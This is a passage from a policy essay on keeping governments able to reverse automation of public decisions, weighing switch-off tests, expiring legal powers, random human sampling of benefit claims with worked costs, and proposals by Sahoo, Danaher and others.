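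Such a threshold would stop a government from removing people from a decision one by one. It would also slow decisions, which may be tolerable in a planning committee but could lead to deaths in missile defence. Even if everyone complied, the threshold could fail, because it would govern how many people take part and not how carefully they think. Nor would it address control of the agenda, unless software that drew up the shortlist counted as a participant.

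Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A pensions ministry could test this by switching off its system in one region for two weeks a year. It would record how many cases the staff decided, how many they got wrong and how long they took to clear the backlog. Comparing the results each year would show how quickly it was becoming harder to go back, which a government could otherwise easily miss until it wanted to do so.

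The test would delay some people's pensions, and managers who knew the date could send their best staff to the region for the two weeks. A ministry might also fail and do nothing, so the rule would need a consequence, such as no further automation until the ministry passed. But the exercises are easier to defend because a ministry that can work for two weeks without its software is better prepared for a cyberattack as well as for a change of policy. In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, Bhorat asks what happens "if the lights go out" and argues that people need alternatives to automated systems partly because technology can fail.

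### Powers that expire

An automated system normally continues until a government ends it, and a government that is busy or divided will leave it running. If the legal power to use the system lapses after five years, the system stops unless the government renews that power. An expiry date therefore counters the last step of the process, in which a loss becomes hard to undo because nobody gets round to undoing it.

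Britain has long applied this idea to its armed forces. Parliament has to pass a new act every five years, or officers lose the power to punish soldiers who disobey. This helps Parliament control the army because soldiers are people. Military robots would keep following orders after the law lapsed, unless their makers had built them to stop.

Legislatures can come to renew expiring powers out of habit. Sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent the following year. Suppose a parliament votes every five years on whether to renew an AI system's mandate, with a 10 per cent chance of refusing each time, or about 2 per cent a year. But if the chance of refusal halves at every vote, parliament will probably never refuse.

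A parliament can hardly refuse to renew a system if the ministry has no assessors left and claimants would go unpaid the next morning. Renewal dates would be more useful if they differed by region and if the ministry had to pass its switch-off test before each vote. Even then, suppliers would probably charge more for a contract that might end early, and a deadlocked parliament could let a good system lapse by accident.

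### Giving people 5 per cent of the cases

Keeping trained staff in reserve would make both the test and the vote more meaningful, but those staff need real cases to stay in practice. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year. It picks 5 per cent at random for officials to decide and gives the rest to a machine. As at the housing council, an official's decision costs £50 and is wrong 5 per cent of the time, while a machine's costs £2 and is wrong 4 per cent of the time.

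The agency would spend £5 million a year if officials made every decision and £200,000 if the machine did. Using both costs £440,000, so the agency gives up a twentieth of the £4.8 million it could save.

At an hour a case, 5,000 claims would keep three or four officials busy full-time. The agency would do better to share the claims among 30 officials with other duties, who would each decide three or four a week. If it had to withdraw the machine, those 30 could work on claims full-time and decide about 45,000 a year, nearly half the total, before the agency trained any new staff. Nobody knows how many cases assessors need to stay in practice, so the agency would have to test its assessors and adjust the number.

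Choosing the claims at random matters because officials who saw only the cases that applicants asked them to reconsider would forget what an ordinary claim looks like. Those cases would also be harder than the machine's, so the agency couldn't compare the officials fairly with the machine.

The comparison can take little work. The machine also decides the 5,000 claims, and the official records her decision before anyone sees the machine's answer. A panel then examines only the claims on which they disagree, without knowing which answer came from whom. If the two make mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 430 claims, with the machine right on 240 and the official right on 190. The difference of 50 is 1 per cent of the sample, which matches the gap between their error rates. The margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points. If only 1 per cent of claims were sampled, it would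 be about 1.9 points, too wide to detect the gap.

The panel would miss any mistake that the official and the machine both made. It would also struggle with claims that have no clear right answer, but a record of those disagreements would still be valuable because it would show the public where the machine decides differently from people doing the same job.

### The people who wait

If these 5,000 claimants waited eight weeks while everyone else got an answer at once, and each week cost each claimant £10, the total cost would be £400,000, more than the agency spends on deciding their claims. The claimants would bear this cost without having volunteered, so that the public can keep a skill in reserve.

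A lottery gives everyone the same chance of being chosen, but the delay can still harm someone who needs the money this week. Most of the delay is avoidable because it comes from a backlog, not from the hour's work. An agency with enough staff to keep the queue to one week would cut the cost of waiting to £50,000. It could also start payments immediately whenever the machine would have approved the claim, and let honest claimants keep the money if the official later disagreed. Urgent cases could skip the sample, although the comparison would then not cover them. Letting anyone opt out would damage the comparison more, because those who stayed might differ from those who left.

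The chosen claimants might even get more accurate decisions. Officials working alone would get about 250 of these claims wrong, compared with 200 for the machine, but the panel can correct mistakes as it finds them. If the panel were always right, the only wrong decisions left would be the 10 or so that both the official and the machine got wrong. Real mistakes would overlap more than this, since a confusing file can mislead both, but two independent opinions and a panel to settle disagreements should still be more accurate than either opinion alone.

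A strong objection to requiring officials to decide every case is that delay and human error harm people, whatever the reason for them. In this agency, the requirement would lead to 1,000 more wrong decisions a year and, with an eight-week queue, £8 million in waiting costs. Having officials decide only a 5 per cent sample would do a twentieth of that harm, but even this would be too much in some services. If software dispatched ambulances better than people could, an agency should not give a random twentieth of emergencies to slower dispatchers for practice. The dispatchers could train on past calls instead, though the service would have to accept that they would be less prepared to take over.

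The objection is also a reason to be selective. It is most important to reserve for people the decisions they would need in order to change the rest, such as where electoral boundaries run. There are few of these, so keeping them in human hands sacrifices little efficiency. But a ministry that draws up the list itself may leave off whatever it finds inconvenient.

### Sahoo's case for slower government

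Sahoo thinks ordinary safeguards of this kind would only postpone the loss. In his simulation, ways to contest decisions and minimum levels of attention to long-term problems delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35. But human capacity can never rise in his model, so safeguards in it can only delay the decline.

Sahoo's alternative is to make government deliberately less efficient. Institutions that work on long-term problems would have constitutionally protected budgets, which only a supermajority could change. High-impact decisions would require human deliberation, even if AI would make better decisions, because the ability to deliberate fades with disuse. Regions, sectors and generations would hold separate, continuing debates about what society should value. To stop a loss of control in one area from spreading, Sahoo would also limit capital flows and corporate political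 speech, and keep cultural institutions independent of both business and the state.

The protected budgets are the most useful part, since they would keep trained people employed through a crisis or a round of cuts. The same protection could also preserve a useless institution for decades, because a minority could block its reform. The limits on political speech are more dangerous because a government could use them against its critics.

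A rule should require people to do the work on a file, because that work might preserve the capacity to govern. It should also keep the waiting as short as possible, since nobody gets any practice while a file sits in a tray for eight weeks.

### Keeping the state dependent on its citizens

The rules so far protect people's role in decisions. Other rules could protect their bargaining power, which they may lose when a government no longer needs their taxes or labour. For example, a country could distribute AI companies' profits equally among its citizens, and let the government tax that income only if parliament consents each year. Citizens would then receive the money before the government could collect any of it.

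This would make revenue less predictable, and a hostile parliament could leave hospitals unfunded. It would fail if software deducted the tax before anyone received the money, because citizens would have nothing to withhold. Evidence from oil states gives it only mild support, since Ross found that taxation explained a modest part of oil's apparent effect on democracy.

Requiring a minimum share of human soldiers and police would keep the state more directly dependent on people. It would cost money, and might lead to more deaths if rival armies automated fully. People can stop an institution from automating against their wishes only if it depends on them in some way. Bhorat recounts that in 2016 the South African retailer Pick n Pay scrapped a trial of self-checkout machines after the country's largest union federation threatened a boycott. The shops needed their customers, whereas claimants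 would gain nothing by boycotting a benefits office.

### Danaher's four remedies

Danaher looks for ways to keep the benefits of algorithms while letting people understand and take part in public decisions. His first remedy is human review, but he doubts it would be enough. Some systems may be too complex for anyone to review, and a law that allowed only understandable ones might sacrifice some of the benefits of algorithms. Ordinary citizens and judges would need experts to explain even the understandable systems, so rule by algorithm would give way to epistocracy, or rule by experts.

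The second remedy is to improve people's minds with drugs or implants. Modest improvements might help more citizens keep up with the experts, but not with a system that sorts billions of records in ways no human could follow. The technology would also have to exist, reach everyone and come with extensive public education.

The third is "sousveillance", in which citizens use cameras and other devices to watch the authorities. A woman with a recording of her benefits interview could prove what she said, but she still wouldn't know why the algorithm refused her.

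The last remedy Danaher considers is pairing each person with their own algorithm. In the simpler version, everyone would have a private AI assistant to interpret the systems that govern them. He objects that governments and large companies hold the best data, that most people would depend on others to build their assistant, and that people might simply obey it. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. Some philosophers reply that a tool can become part of its user's mind, but Danaher answers that someone who uses a calculator does not consciously understand the steps it performs.

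In the more radical form, people would merge with machines, perhaps by replacing parts of the brain or uploading their minds. This is speculative, and it might not help unless people also merged with the systems that govern them. If everybody did that, there might no longer be separate individuals whose participation needed protecting.

Danaher concludes that combining review with enhancement, possibly including partnerships, may be the most viable answer. The law would restrict governments to systems that the best-informed people could understand, and enhancement would bring everyone else closer to their level. He is not optimistic that the enhancement technology would arrive in time.

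Private assistants look much more promising than they did when he wrote in 2016. A claimant can now ask an AI model to read her refusal, compare it with the rules and draft an appeal. His worry about dependence still applies, especially if the same company supplies both her assistant and the agency's system. A rule requiring different suppliers for the two would help.

### When reviewers look for savings

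An efficiency review would quickly identify the 5 per cent sample of claims that officials decide as a possible saving. The sample accounts for 57 per cent of the cost of deciding claims, and officials have a higher error rate than the machine. If developers cut the machine's error rate to 1 per cent, the sample will look even worse by comparison, although people's ability to take over will be just as valuable.

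Other safeguards are vulnerable in the same way, because there can be respectable reasons for weakening them, just as there are for each decision to automate. The Commission presented its changes to Article 22 as simplification, and the EU postponed the AI Act's oversight duties before they ever applied. Australia removed aged care assessors' power to override an algorithm, partly so that a limited budget would be shared out consistently.

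One response is to include the benefit of a safeguard in the accounts. Suppose the agency has a 2 per cent chance each year of having to withdraw its machine. Keeping a reserve of trained staff adds £240,000 a year to the cost of decisions, so the reserve pays for itself if having no trained staff when the machine is withdrawn would cost an extra £12 million or more.

Parliament could also pay for the reserve through an independent auditor, so that the agency would gain nothing by cutting it. But a later parliament could take the money back, and ministers would often be tempted to ask for it. Someone who runs the agency for four years has about an 8 per cent chance of needing the reserve, and could spend the £240,000 a year on something voters would notice.
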